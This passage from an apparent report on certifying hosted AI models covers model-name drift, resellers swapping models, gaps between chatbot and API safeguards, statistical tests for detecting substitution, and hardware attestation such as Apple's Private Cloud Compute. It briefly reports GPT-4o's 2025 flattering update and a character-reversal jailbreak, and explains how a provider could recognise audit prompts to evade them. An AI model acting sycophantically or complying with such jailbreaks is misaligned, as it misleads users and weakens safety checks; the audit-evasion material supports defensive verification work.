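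That claim is too strong for a customer who trusts nobody. The customer sends a request that names a hash but, without a copy of the files or an attestation report, has only Replicate's word that its servers ran the deployment with that hash. Of the three claims that verification has to keep separate, the hash establishes only which file Replicate means. It doesn't establish whether a machine loaded that file or whether the answer came from it.

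The hash is still useful because it rules out accidental drift, as long as Replicate's software works as intended, and makes the company's promise exact. If Replicate swapped the model behind a hash, it could not say that the identifier was never meant to stay fixed, as a provider using a general model name can. The hash is also evidence that binding an evaluation to a fixed deployment is technically feasible. A provider that revises its prompts and filters every few days would have more to hash than a host of packaged models, but each of those files is small.

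### Referential stability

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* gives a formal account of what a name would have to do for a safety finding to stay attached to it. Let *i* be an identifier, such as a model name. Let *C* be the context in which people want to rely on the finding: a period, a country, a group of users, or some combination. Each observation *c* in that context reaches some configuration, written r(i; c), where *r* is whatever mechanism turns the name into a running system. The identifier is referentially stable over *C* if there is one configuration *s* such that

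r(i; c) = s for every c in C

A configuration includes anything that may materially affect the behaviour in question, such as weights, prompts, filters and hardware. A claim about the system is *bound* if stability holds and *unbound* if it fails. An unbound claim may be true of the system someone examined, but a later reader cannot use the name to identify that system.

Suppose an authority certifies a chatbot for use in the European Union during 2026. In March, the provider tests a new safety filter on five percent of European users. The chatbot's name now refers to two configurations within the certificate's context, so stability fails, even though the provider has not lied and the new filter may be better. A certificate that covered only January would have remained bound.

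Software identifiers differ in whether they can be changed to refer to something else. In Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of code, a commit's identifier is a hash of its contents, so it always refers to the same commit. A tag, such as the label on a release, by convention keeps pointing to the same commit, but someone can move it. A branch is meant to move as new commits are added. Hosted model names resemble branches or, at best, tags, but people who cite them in safety reports often treat them as fixed, like commit identifiers.

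Two incidents show how outsiders depend on the provider to know which version of a model is deployed. In April 2025 users noticed that GPT-4o had become oddly flattering. The change is certain because OpenAI confirmed that a training update had caused it. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, and the model's name stayed the same throughout, but a researcher who had tested GPT-4o the week before had reason to doubt that the results still applied. In late December 2025 reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. Regulators in several jurisdictions responded, but it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed as the remedy.

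### What OpenAI's fingerprint field establishes

One provider, OpenAI, returns more than a model name with answers from its older API. The system_fingerprint field contains a short string that OpenAI says identifies the backend configuration that served the request. OpenAI advised developers to treat a change in the string as a sign that the system had changed. If the string were a stable reference, an authority could record it at assessment and users could compare it with the one on their own answers.

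*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* tested this with 69,600 requests between 11 March and 10 May 2026, sent in batches of 100 under six model names, four of which were dated snapshots. Every request used the same account, location, prompt and random seed, and a temperature of zero (the setting that makes a model's choice of words as predictable as possible). Because everything the customer controls stayed fixed, any variation in the field came from OpenAI's side.

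| Model name | Share of the commonest fingerprint | Different fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The fingerprint field is useless as a reference value. Even for the most consistent of these names, an authority that had recorded the most common fingerprint would have seen a mismatch on 81 percent of requests.

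OpenAI has never documented exactly what the string depends on, so the study does not show that OpenAI changed the weights 223 times in two months. New serving software or a different type of hardware could plausibly alter the string while the weights stay the same, and a large service spreads its requests over many machines that may not be set up identically. The study reports no comparison of the answers that came with different fingerprints, so it gives no evidence that any of the changes affected behaviour.

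Under the study's definition, stability fails when a name leads to *materially* different configurations. The experiment shows that the fingerprint varies under a fixed name. OpenAI's description of the fingerprint field makes it reasonable to infer that the underlying configurations vary too, but the data cannot show that they vary in ways that matter for safety. A constant fingerprint would not have proved that the configurations were stable either, since OpenAI generates the string and could return the same one whatever it ran.

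The fingerprints seem to track some real difference between snapshots, mixed with a lot of detail about the system that serves them. The general name "gpt-4o" and the snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" shared 121 values, 94 percent of the snapshot's total, which fits OpenAI's statement that the general name pointed to that snapshot. The other two GPT-4o snapshots shared no values with any other name.

The single system_fingerprint string covers too much for certification. A useful field would change whenever part of the kernel changed, and only then, perhaps with separate values for the weights, the system prompt and the filters. OpenAI instead now marks system_fingerprint as deprecated and omits it from its newer API.

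### Llama 4 on LMArena

In the cases so far, the worry is that a provider changes a model after someone assesses it. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, by contrast, the model people assessed was never the one Meta released.

LMArena is a public leaderboard on which visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, which put it in second place. The score belonged to what Meta's announcement called an experimental chat version, which differed from the Maverick weights that anyone could download. After complaints, LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the model had been customised to appeal to human voters. LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

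Meta's own announcement mentioned the experimental version, though not prominently, so nobody had to infer the substitution from test results. Meta did not disclose how it had tuned that version, and it did not release the weights. Outsiders can only infer whether it meant to mislead. The fall of thirty places suggests that people can learn little about one variant by assessing another from the same family, at least on a measure as sensitive to style as a popularity vote.

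LMArena could correct the record because Maverick's weights were public, so it could run the released model itself. If Meta had offered Maverick only as a hosted service, LMArena would have had to rely on Meta to say which variant the second entry was. A certificate tied to hashes of the tested files would have prevented the confusion.

### Resellers

A reseller is another company between the developer and the user, and it has its own reasons to cut costs. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 using their own credentials, typically get around the developer's regional restrictions, and do not document where they send requests. The researchers traced 17 of these services through the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of them.

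The researchers tested three of the 17 resellers between September and December 2025, checking eight model names at each, or 24 endpoints in all. At 11 of them (45.83 percent), a fingerprinting method that compares a model's answers with those of known models identified a different model from the one being sold. Another three endpoints matched the right model, but much more loosely than the official API did. These figures do not cover the other 14 resellers, which the researchers did not test in this way.

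The strongest evidence comes from direct comparisons with the official service. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API, but about 37 percent through each of the three resellers. The scores don't show what the resellers were running, but customers who bought it for medical questions did not get the service Google sells.

Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. If they are right, the fault was in a setting, and a hash of the weights would have matched too. A certificate for that model would have to include the reasoning budget in the kernel, just as Ammann's traffic-light kernel had to include its timings.

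It is less certain which model produced the answers in a failed test. Two resellers' "GPT-5" gave answers that looked like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics exam. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 3.33 percent on the same exam when the researchers ran it themselves. A model of about that size is very unlikely to have come so close to GPT-5, so either the fingerprint was wrong or the resellers sent different requests to different models. Some of the other mismatches pointed to a more expensive model than the one being sold. One reseller's GPT-5-mini looked like the full GPT-5, a substitution that a reseller trying to cheat customers would have little reason to make.

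The 11 failures are still too many to attribute to chance. In tests on endpoints the researchers set up themselves, the method wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the honest ones. At that rate, 24 honest resold endpoints would produce roughly one failure. Something was wrong at many of the resold endpoints, and substitution is the most likely explanation for several. For example, one sold as GPT-4o-mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B and also did badly at mathematics.

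Zhang and colleagues use the term "deceptive model claim" for an endpoint that is sold under one model's name but whose fingerprint matches another model. They state that the term does not establish what the operator intended. A reseller may have bought from a dishonest supplier, and since none of the resellers documents how it reaches the original model, an outsider cannot tell where along the chain a swap took place.

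Resellers can also distort a safety assessment. Under a jailbreak that reverses the characters in a harmful request, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness, while all three resellers' versions scored 0.67 or 0.68. A researcher who tested through one of these resellers would have reported the model as safer than it was. An authority should therefore insist on knowing how the channel it tests through connects to the model.

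### The chatbot and the developer interface

A company can also serve the right model but leave out some of the safeguards around it. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes two protections in the company's consumer chatbot, Claude.ai. A system prompt adds instructions on political neutrality to every conversation, and a banner directs people who ask about voting to a nonpartisan source of information. Developers who use the API normally write their own system prompts and build their own interfaces, so a banner on Claude.ai does not appear in their products.

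That difference became an issue before the US midterm elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) covered a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14 percent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, as were one in three of Claude's. Anthropic responded that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got similar results on the web version.

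The test established the error rate, but Anthropic said only that its explanation "may" apply. NPR's report does not establish which safeguards were missing or how many answers their absence affected. If the web results were comparable, the missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. Anthropic's response still confirms that the company does not regard the two interfaces as equivalent.

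Companies have given this explanation before. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that, after an earlier round of election testing, two companies said the testers had missed the election safeguards because they used APIs. Anthropic told the outlet at the time that its safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API version later.

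If a certificate for Claude rested on the election safeguards, the API would offer the same weights under the same name but lack part of the assessed kernel. This isn't deceptive, since a developer building a coding tool has no use for an election banner. But a voter who asks the same question through another company's app, built on the API, may not know that the safeguards are missing, and matching the weights alone would not reveal it.

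An assessment may cover either the model alone or the product built on it. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600 prompts in a test of its election policy, and adds that deployed models run with further monitoring and a system prompt. This suggests that Anthropic tested the model without those additions. If so, the API may be closer than the chatbot to what was tested, but Anthropic does not specify the test configuration.

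An outsider also cannot assume that a provider's API and chatbot run the same model. Seven of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall run both an API and a consumer chatbot, and none of the seven discloses which dated model version its chatbot uses. If a certificate names only a model, readers therefore have to guess which interface it covers. To prevent this, the certificate would have to list the interfaces it covers and, for each one, the prompt and filters that belong to the kernel.

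## Testing a hosted model by its answers

An outsider who cannot inspect a provider's servers can still study the servers' answers. Different models favour different words, so a large enough sample of answers contains some evidence about which model wrote it. Researchers used such evidence to show that several resellers were probably serving the wrong model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, stated the general problem in statistical terms and tested the known methods against providers that try to avoid detection.

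A language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random, using probabilities it calculates from the text so far. For any prompt x it therefore has a probability distribution over possible answers y, written P(y | x). Cai and colleagues test one hypothesis against another:

H₀: P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x

H₁: P_actual(y | x) ≠ P_spec(y | x) for some prompt x

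P_spec is the output distribution of the advertised model, and P_actual is the output distribution of whatever the provider runs. The auditor sees only samples from P_actual and can wrongly flag an honest provider or miss a substitution. Auditors usually fix the false-alarm rate at 5 percent and then measure the test's power, its chance of catching a real substitution. At that rate, a test with 5 percent power is useless because it flags dishonest providers no more often than honest ones.

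Unlike a hash comparison, a test of the model's answers finds only differences big enough to show up in the sample. If the test rejects H₀, the auditor knows that the answers differ, but the cause could be the weights, the system prompt or the sampling settings. If the test doesn't reject H₀, there may still be a difference that was too small or too rare to find.

### Model Equality Testing

The main statistical test that Cai and colleagues tried came from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets of answers:

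MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers from the trusted copy, z and z′ are two answers from the API, E is the average over many pairs, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The auditor adds the average similarity within each set of answers and subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel.

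Suppose the prompt asks for a colour. The trusted copy answers "red" 75 percent of the time and "blue" 25 percent, while the API gives each answer half the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.625, two from the API with probability 0.5, and one from each source with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.625 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.125. Even when the provider is honest, real samples almost never give an MMD of exactly zero. The auditor therefore repeats the calculation on pairs of samples that both come from the trusted copy, and flags the API only if its MMD is higher than 95 percent of those values.

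Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per snippet, their test had a median power of 77.4 percent against quantized models and models with watermarks (hidden patterns that let a provider recognise its own text). It was much weaker at distinguishing a 16-bit copy from a 32-bit one. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the researchers trained the model on code and tested it on Wikipedia. A certifier may therefore be able to detect altered weights without guessing which skill the operator changed.

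"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests, run in the summer of 2024, of 31 endpoints covering four Llama models at nine commercial providers. Each endpoint cost less than a dollar to test. Eleven failed, giving answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. Chance would have produced one or two failures if all 31 had been faithful. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been. This is good evidence that the services differed from Meta's weights, but the test can't distinguish a provider that set up the sampling wrongly from one that quantized the model to save money.

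### Cai and colleagues' experiments

Cai and colleagues concentrated on quantized copies, whose answers differ very little from the original's. They first trained classifiers to recognise a model's style, using 10,000 answers from each version of four models. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98 percent of the time, and larger from smaller models in one series about 80 percent. Cai and colleagues' classifiers distinguished the original models from their 8-bit copies with an accuracy of 48.7 to 51.65 percent, about the same as chance.

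They also asked each model to identify itself 500 times. The models could usually name their family and developer, but they gave their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5 percent of the time. A provider can also tamper with the answers. When a system prompt told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, their answers became much less reliable, although a Mistral model sometimes contradicted the prompt.

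The MMD test's power stayed below 20 percent, and usually near 5, on three models of seven or eight billion parameters, even when the 8-bit copy answered every request. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Gao and colleagues, who reported strong power against 8-bit copies of much the same models, with the same kind of prompt and answer length. A certifier would do well to measure the test's power on its own model before relying on either result. The test had more power on two 70-billion-parameter models, but that power fell to about 5 percent when the provider sent only 20 percent of requests to the 8-bit copy.

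Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The questions are public, so a provider can recognise them and send them to the genuine model. Gao and colleagues add that benchmark audits typically take only the model's most likely answer. Two models can agree on that answer and still differ in the other answers they might give.

Some APIs return each token's log probability, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. An auditor can run the trusted copy on the same text and compare the values, but a discrepancy doesn't prove that the model has changed. Computers round the results of long sums, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests together. If a server running the unchanged model returns −0.51 for a token in the morning and −0.53 in the afternoon, the auditor has to tolerate a gap of that size, so a quantized copy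 that returns −0.52 would pass.

In April 2025 Cai and colleagues thought that log probabilities, where available, offered stronger guarantees than text. In the later conference version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, they concluded that honest services vary too much for the method to work. They called software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and recommended trusted execution environments instead.

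This conclusion is too strong for one use of log probabilities. The values vary from run to run, but *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* averages them over repeated requests for a single token, which cancels much of the random variation. This makes it cheap to monitor whether an endpoint has changed since the last check. A certifier could take the first reading on the day of the assessment, but only if the API returns log probabilities. In March 2025, four of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues surveyed did not, including Anthropic's, and a provider can withdraw the feature at any time.

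### Cheaper tests from 2026

When language models are asked to choose at random, they favour certain answers, and these differ from model to model. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) used these differences to fingerprint models, asking ten such questions (a colour, a city, a coin flip and so on) in four languages. He collected 326,047 answers from 165 models for $34.44.

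With all 40 combinations of question and language, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3 percent, meaning it wrongly rejected 7.3 percent of genuine models and wrongly accepted 7.3 percent of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 requests, the rate was 10.6 percent. These error rates are respectable for a test that costs a few cents, but too high to justify an accusation. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints were impostors, the full test would catch about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 69 genuine ones.

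Those error rates also come from comparing two halves of the same model's answers. Accuracy fell when the trusted sample came from one hosting company and the test sample from another, a comparison customers would often have to make. Bruckner also had to leave out models whose hidden reasoning cannot be switched off, because they give their one-word answers only after that reasoning, and this exclusion leaves a serious gap for anyone certifying a reasoning model.

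Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, used a similar idea to audit relays, another name for resellers. An audit asks five multiple-choice questions 50 times each. For the four models they costed, each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. More than 99.5 percent of decisions for those models were correct, averaged over honest service and replacement by each of 15 other models. The auditor must first collect 5,000 answers from a trusted endpoint, which costs up to $0.96, but the answers can be reused in later audits.

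The method can also estimate what share of requests a substitute answered. Suppose the advertised model answers "7" to some question 80 percent of the time and the substitute does so 30 percent of the time. If the relay returns "7" 65 percent of the time, the best estimate is that the substitute answered 30 percent of the requests, because 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30 = 65. In simulations where the true share was half, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and 3 points with 1,000. The simulated relay always used a substitute whose fingerprint the auditor already had, and it chose which requests to send to the substitute at random, so estimates on a real relay could be considerably worse.

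Harmless settings also change the answers, which is the bigger practical problem. When Miao and colleagues added instructions to DeepSeek's unchanged model, such as to answer in lowercase or in JSON (a structured data format), the audit flagged it at least 99 percent of the time. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that when an honest provider adds a system prompt, text-based tests can wrongly indicate that the model was swapped. A certifier may want this alarm, since the system prompt often belongs to the kernel, but the alarm doesn't identify which component changed.

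Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, tackled both harmless settings and partial substitution. Their auditor holds the model's weights, sends 200 ordinary prompts once each, and calculates how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ²

For the token at position t, sₜ is its surprisal (higher for less probable tokens), Hₜ is the average surprisal the model would produce at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. An answer from the advertised model should score near zero, and a score above 3 should be rare. Changing the temperature shifts all the scores together, so the auditor first finds the temperature that brings their average back to about zero. A substitute's answers tend to remain unusual at any temperature. The auditor flags the provider if the number of scores still above 3 exceeds a threshold, which was between five and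 eight out of 200. That threshold comes from running the same procedure on the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

On 26 honest endpoints, serving Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges plus two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The power depended heavily on the substitute, as these results for Qwen3.8-27B with longer answers and the providers' default settings show:

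| Substitute | 5% of requests substituted | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 74% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from another host | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The two bottom rows concern the same substitute, so whether the test detects it can depend on how a company hosts the model. In the last case, power stayed at or below 7 percent even with 400 requests, which is a problem for an authority worried about rollbacks.

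When Mei and colleagues recalibrated Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate the same legitimate settings, it never detected 10 percent substitution with 200 requests. Their own test is tolerant partly because it counts certain lower-precision copies as legitimate. If a certificate specified full precision, the certifier would have to remove those copies from the calibration, and it is unclear how well the test would then catch quantization.

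Identity tests can also miss a cut in reasoning effort, as may have happened with the resold Gemini 2.5 Flash. In *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) send a relay the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the paid reasoning effort and once at a lower one. If the relay secretly treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be better, so the paid request would win seven times in a row less than 1 percent of the time. The method needs no trusted copy of the model. It worked for 20 of 27 models, for as little as $0.001, and wrongly cleared 3.7 percent of downgraded services. But GPT-6 Astra solved the hardest puzzles even at low effort, so the test had no difference in quality to detect. Auditors will need harder puzzles as models improve.

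### How many checks are enough

The number of checks an auditor needs depends on how often the provider cheats. Suppose it sends a share r of requests to a substitute, and each check of a substituted answer detects it with probability d. The chance of catching at least one in n independent checks is

1 − (1 − rd)ⁿ

If the provider substitutes 1 percent of answers and every check is perfect, the auditor needs 299 checks to have a 95 percent chance of catching a substitution. If a check catches a substituted answer only a fifth of the time, the auditor needs about 1,500.

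| Share of requests substituted | Checks needed if d = 1 | Checks needed if d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 1,497 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14,978 |

The formula assumes no false alarms. If a check wrongly flags one honest answer in a thousand, an honest provider has a 78 percent chance of at least one flag over 1,497 checks. An auditor with imperfect checks therefore can't treat a single flag as proof and has to compare the number of flags with a threshold, as Mei and colleagues do. The table suits a check that is conclusive for a single answer, such as whether it carries a valid signature from attested hardware, rather than tests on text, which need a whole batch of answers.

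The auditor also has to spread its checks across times, regions and types of customer, because a provider that switches to a cheaper model only at busy hours will pass any check made outside those hours.

### When the provider recognises the test

These figures hold only if the provider treats test requests like any others. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in laboratory tests, and an API provider could detect tests more easily than Volkswagen did, because it can read every request before choosing a model. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could check prompts against a list of known test questions, send the matches to the genuine model and send the rest to a cheaper one. Fifty copies of the same question about a random number would be easy to spot. Miao and colleagues acknowledge the problem and leave it for future work.

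Bruckner replies that the auditor can reword the questions endlessly, and that a provider able to imitate the model's answers to all of them would more or less have to run the model, so cheating would no longer be worthwhile. But the provider only needs to recognise requests for a random colour or number, however they are worded, and a small language model could probably do that with little compute. Bruckner also has not yet tested whether the fingerprint survives rewording.

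Providers find it harder to spot a test that consists of ordinary requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* presents a method designed to avoid recognisable patterns. The auditor sends each prompt once, generates about 100 answers to it on a trusted copy, and ranks the provider's answer among them by the probability the trusted copy assigns to each. An honest provider's answers should be spread evenly through the rankings. Mei and colleagues also send each prompt only once, and take many of their prompts from real conversations. A provider trying to recognise such a test by its content would have to serve the genuine model for most ordinary requests, which would remove most of the savings.

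None of this hides who is asking, which I think is a bigger problem than what the prompts contain. If the certification authority always uses the same account, the provider can run the assessed kernel for that account only. The authority would have to buy access under ordinary customers' names, or ask real customers to pass on some of their prompts and answers. It should write permission for this into the certification contract, since the provider's terms may otherwise forbid it.

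### What a certifier with the reference weights can do

A customer of a closed model has nothing independent to compare its answers with. The trusted endpoint in Bruckner's and Miao and colleagues' tests is usually the developer's own API, which works for catching a reseller but not for detecting changes the developer has made to the model. The customer can compare today's answers with last month's to detect a change, as Gao and colleagues suggest, but cannot tell which version the authority assessed.

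A certifier that kept the assessed weights can generate reference answers to any prompt at any time, including new prompts. It can also calculate the probability the assessed model assigns to each answer, which the two single-request tests require. If it also holds the system prompt and sampling settings, it can run its copy exactly as the certificate specifies. It then has to allow for only a few legitimate settings, instead of the long list that Mei and colleagues had to allow for, and can make the test stricter without accusing honest providers.

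Before the certificate takes effect, the authority can also create the substitutes it fears most, such as a quantized copy or the previous release, mix their answers with genuine ones, and measure how often the test detects them. If the test has 7 percent power against the previous release, a pass is almost no evidence against a rollback. If the provider cooperates, the authority can recompute individual answers from a shared random seed as well as compare distributions. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts this approach with the tests described here.

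If the authority holds the weights, it must keep them secret and have enough hardware to run the model. Mei and colleagues worked with models of 27 and 31 billion parameters on a single processor, but a leading company's largest model would need far more hardware, especially for a test that generates 100 answers per prompt.

Ordinary prompts also reveal little about a safety filter, because they seldom trigger it. An operator could remove the filter and still pass every test of word choice. The authority therefore needs a second set of requests that the assessed filter blocks, which it can confirm using its own copy. Recognising these requests would help a dishonest operator less than recognising other test prompts, because if the operator turned the filter on for everything that resembled them, it would filter real harmful requests too. The operator would gain much only by recognising the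 authority's account.

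## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: an attested AI service in production

Testing a hosted model by its answers works only if the provider cannot recognise the tests. Remote attestation instead uses evidence from the server's hardware, and Apple has run a consumer AI service that relies on it since 2024. The service, Private Cloud Compute (PCC), handles requests that are too demanding for the models on an iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple designed it so that only the user, and not even Apple's staff, could read those requests. To make this checkable, Apple had to let a user's device verify a server's software before sending it anything, which is much the same ability that a certification authority needs.

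### One request, from phone to server

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered Apple's software and found that a Mac sends an email to PCC to be summarised but proofreads it on the device. The Mac makes this choice without telling the user.

*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's June 2024 account of the design, describes a signed list of all the code that may run on a given server. A security processor called the Secure Enclave loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the server is running. Apple records the measurements of each release in a public transparency log. It also promises to publish the software within 90 days of the log entry, so that researchers can compare the two.

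Each server needs an identity as well. Apple takes high-resolution images of the components during manufacture, seals the server with a tamper switch and checks it again at the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. It then issues a certificate for keys that the server's Secure Enclave protects. The request itself goes through four steps:

1. The phone asks for servers through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's internet address. Apple's load balancer, which doesn't know who is asking, proposes a small group of servers that are likely to be free.
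2. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation report, and looks for the reported measurement in the transparency log.
3. The phone encrypts the request and gives the key only to the servers that passed.
4. One of those servers decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the user's data.

In an invented example, the log contains two releases, 7d10 and 83be, and the three proposed servers report 83be, 83be and 19fa. The phone encrypts the request only for the first two servers. Apple could still route it to the third, by mistake or on purpose, but that server could not read it, so the protection works even if nobody notices the bad result.

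There is independent evidence that the phone checks the server's attestation. Dittmar and colleagues traced requests through iOS 26.2 and macOS 15.5 and identified the program that performs this check, whose source code Apple has published. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, from October 2024, describes tools for checking the log and running the server software on a Mac, and a bounty of up to $100,000 for getting a PCC server to run unattested code.

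Outsiders still can't compile Apple's source code into the program that Apple ships because, as Dittmar and colleagues point out, Apple publishes only part of the source and its builds are not reproducible. A researcher can confirm that a downloaded program is the logged one, but then has to work out what it does from the compiled code. The "trusted build" for American voting machines exists to avoid this problem.

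A phone also checks only that Apple has logged a release, not that anyone has examined it. For up to 90 days, phones could be sending emails to software that no outsider has seen. The log deters Apple from publishing a bad release, because Apple could not later remove the entry without detection, but it doesn't require anyone to approve the release first, as a certificate does.

### What the measurement covers

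Apple commits to including all code on the server in the attestation. Its statement about model weights is weaker. In its launch account, Apple says that "model assets" get the same integrity protection as code. This protects the files from tampering, but Apple does not say there that the attestation the phone checks identifies the model.

Dittmar and colleagues found that the phone's request has separate fields for the name of the model, an adapter (a small set of extra weights for a particular task) and the tokenizer. Attested software then acts on the model name, which is better than relying on a provider's word but weaker than having a hash of the weights in the attestation report. Even though the researchers had taken the phone's software apart, they checked whether the model had changed during their tests by re-running some earlier prompts and comparing the answers. The results stayed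 the same from December 2025 to early March 2026, although a new model had been announced in January.

Apple's launch account does not mention safety filters. The attestation would cover a filter written as a program on the server, because that would count as code. It is unclear whether it would cover a filter that consists of a list of phrases or a small classifier model, just as it is unclear for the weights. The server's attestation would not cover a filter that runs on the phone.

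It is also unclear whether the measurement covers all of a server's settings. The contents page of Apple's security guide, as recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, lists a chapter on "runtime-configurable properties and cloud-distributed assets" that manage a server's behaviour while it is running. A certifier would need to know whether changing each of these changes the measurement.

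Dittmar and colleagues found that one check on access tokens appears in Apple's published code but seemed to be inactive on the live servers. The check has nothing to do with the model, and the servers may run different code from the published version. But if a setting outside the measurement turns the check off, the measurement stays the same. An operator could switch off a safety filter in the same way.

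None of this is a technical limit. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to AI models inside TEEs, describes a way to include the weights in the measurement. Servers load weights after start-up, when the hardware has already recorded its measurement. Tinfoil therefore splits the weights into four-kilobyte blocks, hashes each block, and combines the hashes in stages into a single 32-byte value. It puts that value into the operating system's start-up command, which the hardware measures. The operating system then checks each block as it reads it and returns an error if the block doesn't match.

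Loading a model this way takes about 80 percent longer in Tinfoil's worst-case test, but the model runs at full speed once loaded into the graphics processor's memory. The method also works for secret weights, because the 32-byte value reveals nothing useful about them. A certifier could calculate the value during its assessment and publish it. Users could then check that a server was set up to load the assessed weights without seeing the weights themselves.

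Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles for a service that keeps both users' data and the model secret. The program inside the TEE is a general-purpose loader that proves its identity to a key server, receives the key to the encrypted weights, and decrypts and runs them. The paper notes that the same loader may serve many different models. Engineers therefore rarely have to change it, but a measurement of the loader alone doesn't identify the model, even if the privacy design is sound. For a certifier to identify the model, the loader would also have to check the weights against a measured hash, as Tinfoil's servers do, or report the hash of what it loaded.

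### Apple's service in 2026

When PCC began, Apple designed the server chips, wrote the software and ran the data centres. *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposal for private AI services on widely available hardware, objects that the operator and the root of trust (the part whose signature everything else relies on) are "essentially the same party". The objection is fair, because a phone that checks a signature from an Apple chip still relies on Apple not to have built a chip that signs false reports. The images, tamper switches and outside observer make it harder for others to interfere with the hardware, but do less to constrain Apple.

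In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the new servers use Intel processors, NVIDIA graphics processors and Google's Titan security chip, and run models that Apple built with technology from Google's Gemini. For components that could leak user data if compromised, attestation now relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google Cloud hardware in the fleet.

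This partly answers the objection in *OpenPcc*, since a false report from one of these servers would probably require help from more than one company. But it applies only to the Google servers, and PCC still runs on Apple's own chips too. Apple also keeps complete control over the software on both. Its devices trust only PCC software that Apple has approved, so a second vendor's chip can confirm which release is running but not whether that release is any good.

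Apple also began the expansion before all the protections were in place. It said in June that the Google servers would move gradually towards the full set during a summer preview, and that it would update its security guide later in the year. A certificate issued during such a preview would have to list the protections active on its date.

### Cohere's two routes

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells businesses a comparable service called Model Vault Encrypted, which was still in beta in August 2026. Each customer gets its own servers. According to Cohere's *Supported Models*, the servers can run open models such as Google's Gemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen on NVIDIA H100 graphics processors. The customer installs the Cohere proxy, a program that checks the attestation and refuses to connect if the check fails.

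Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two ways to do the check, depending on the main processor. With AMD processors, the customer's proxy sends a fresh random number, receives the raw evidence and appraises it on the customer's machine. With Intel processors, an outside service called Intel Trust Authority appraises the evidence and issues a signed token, valid for a few minutes, which the proxy verifies. The standard term for the first arrangement is "background check", and for the second, "passport".

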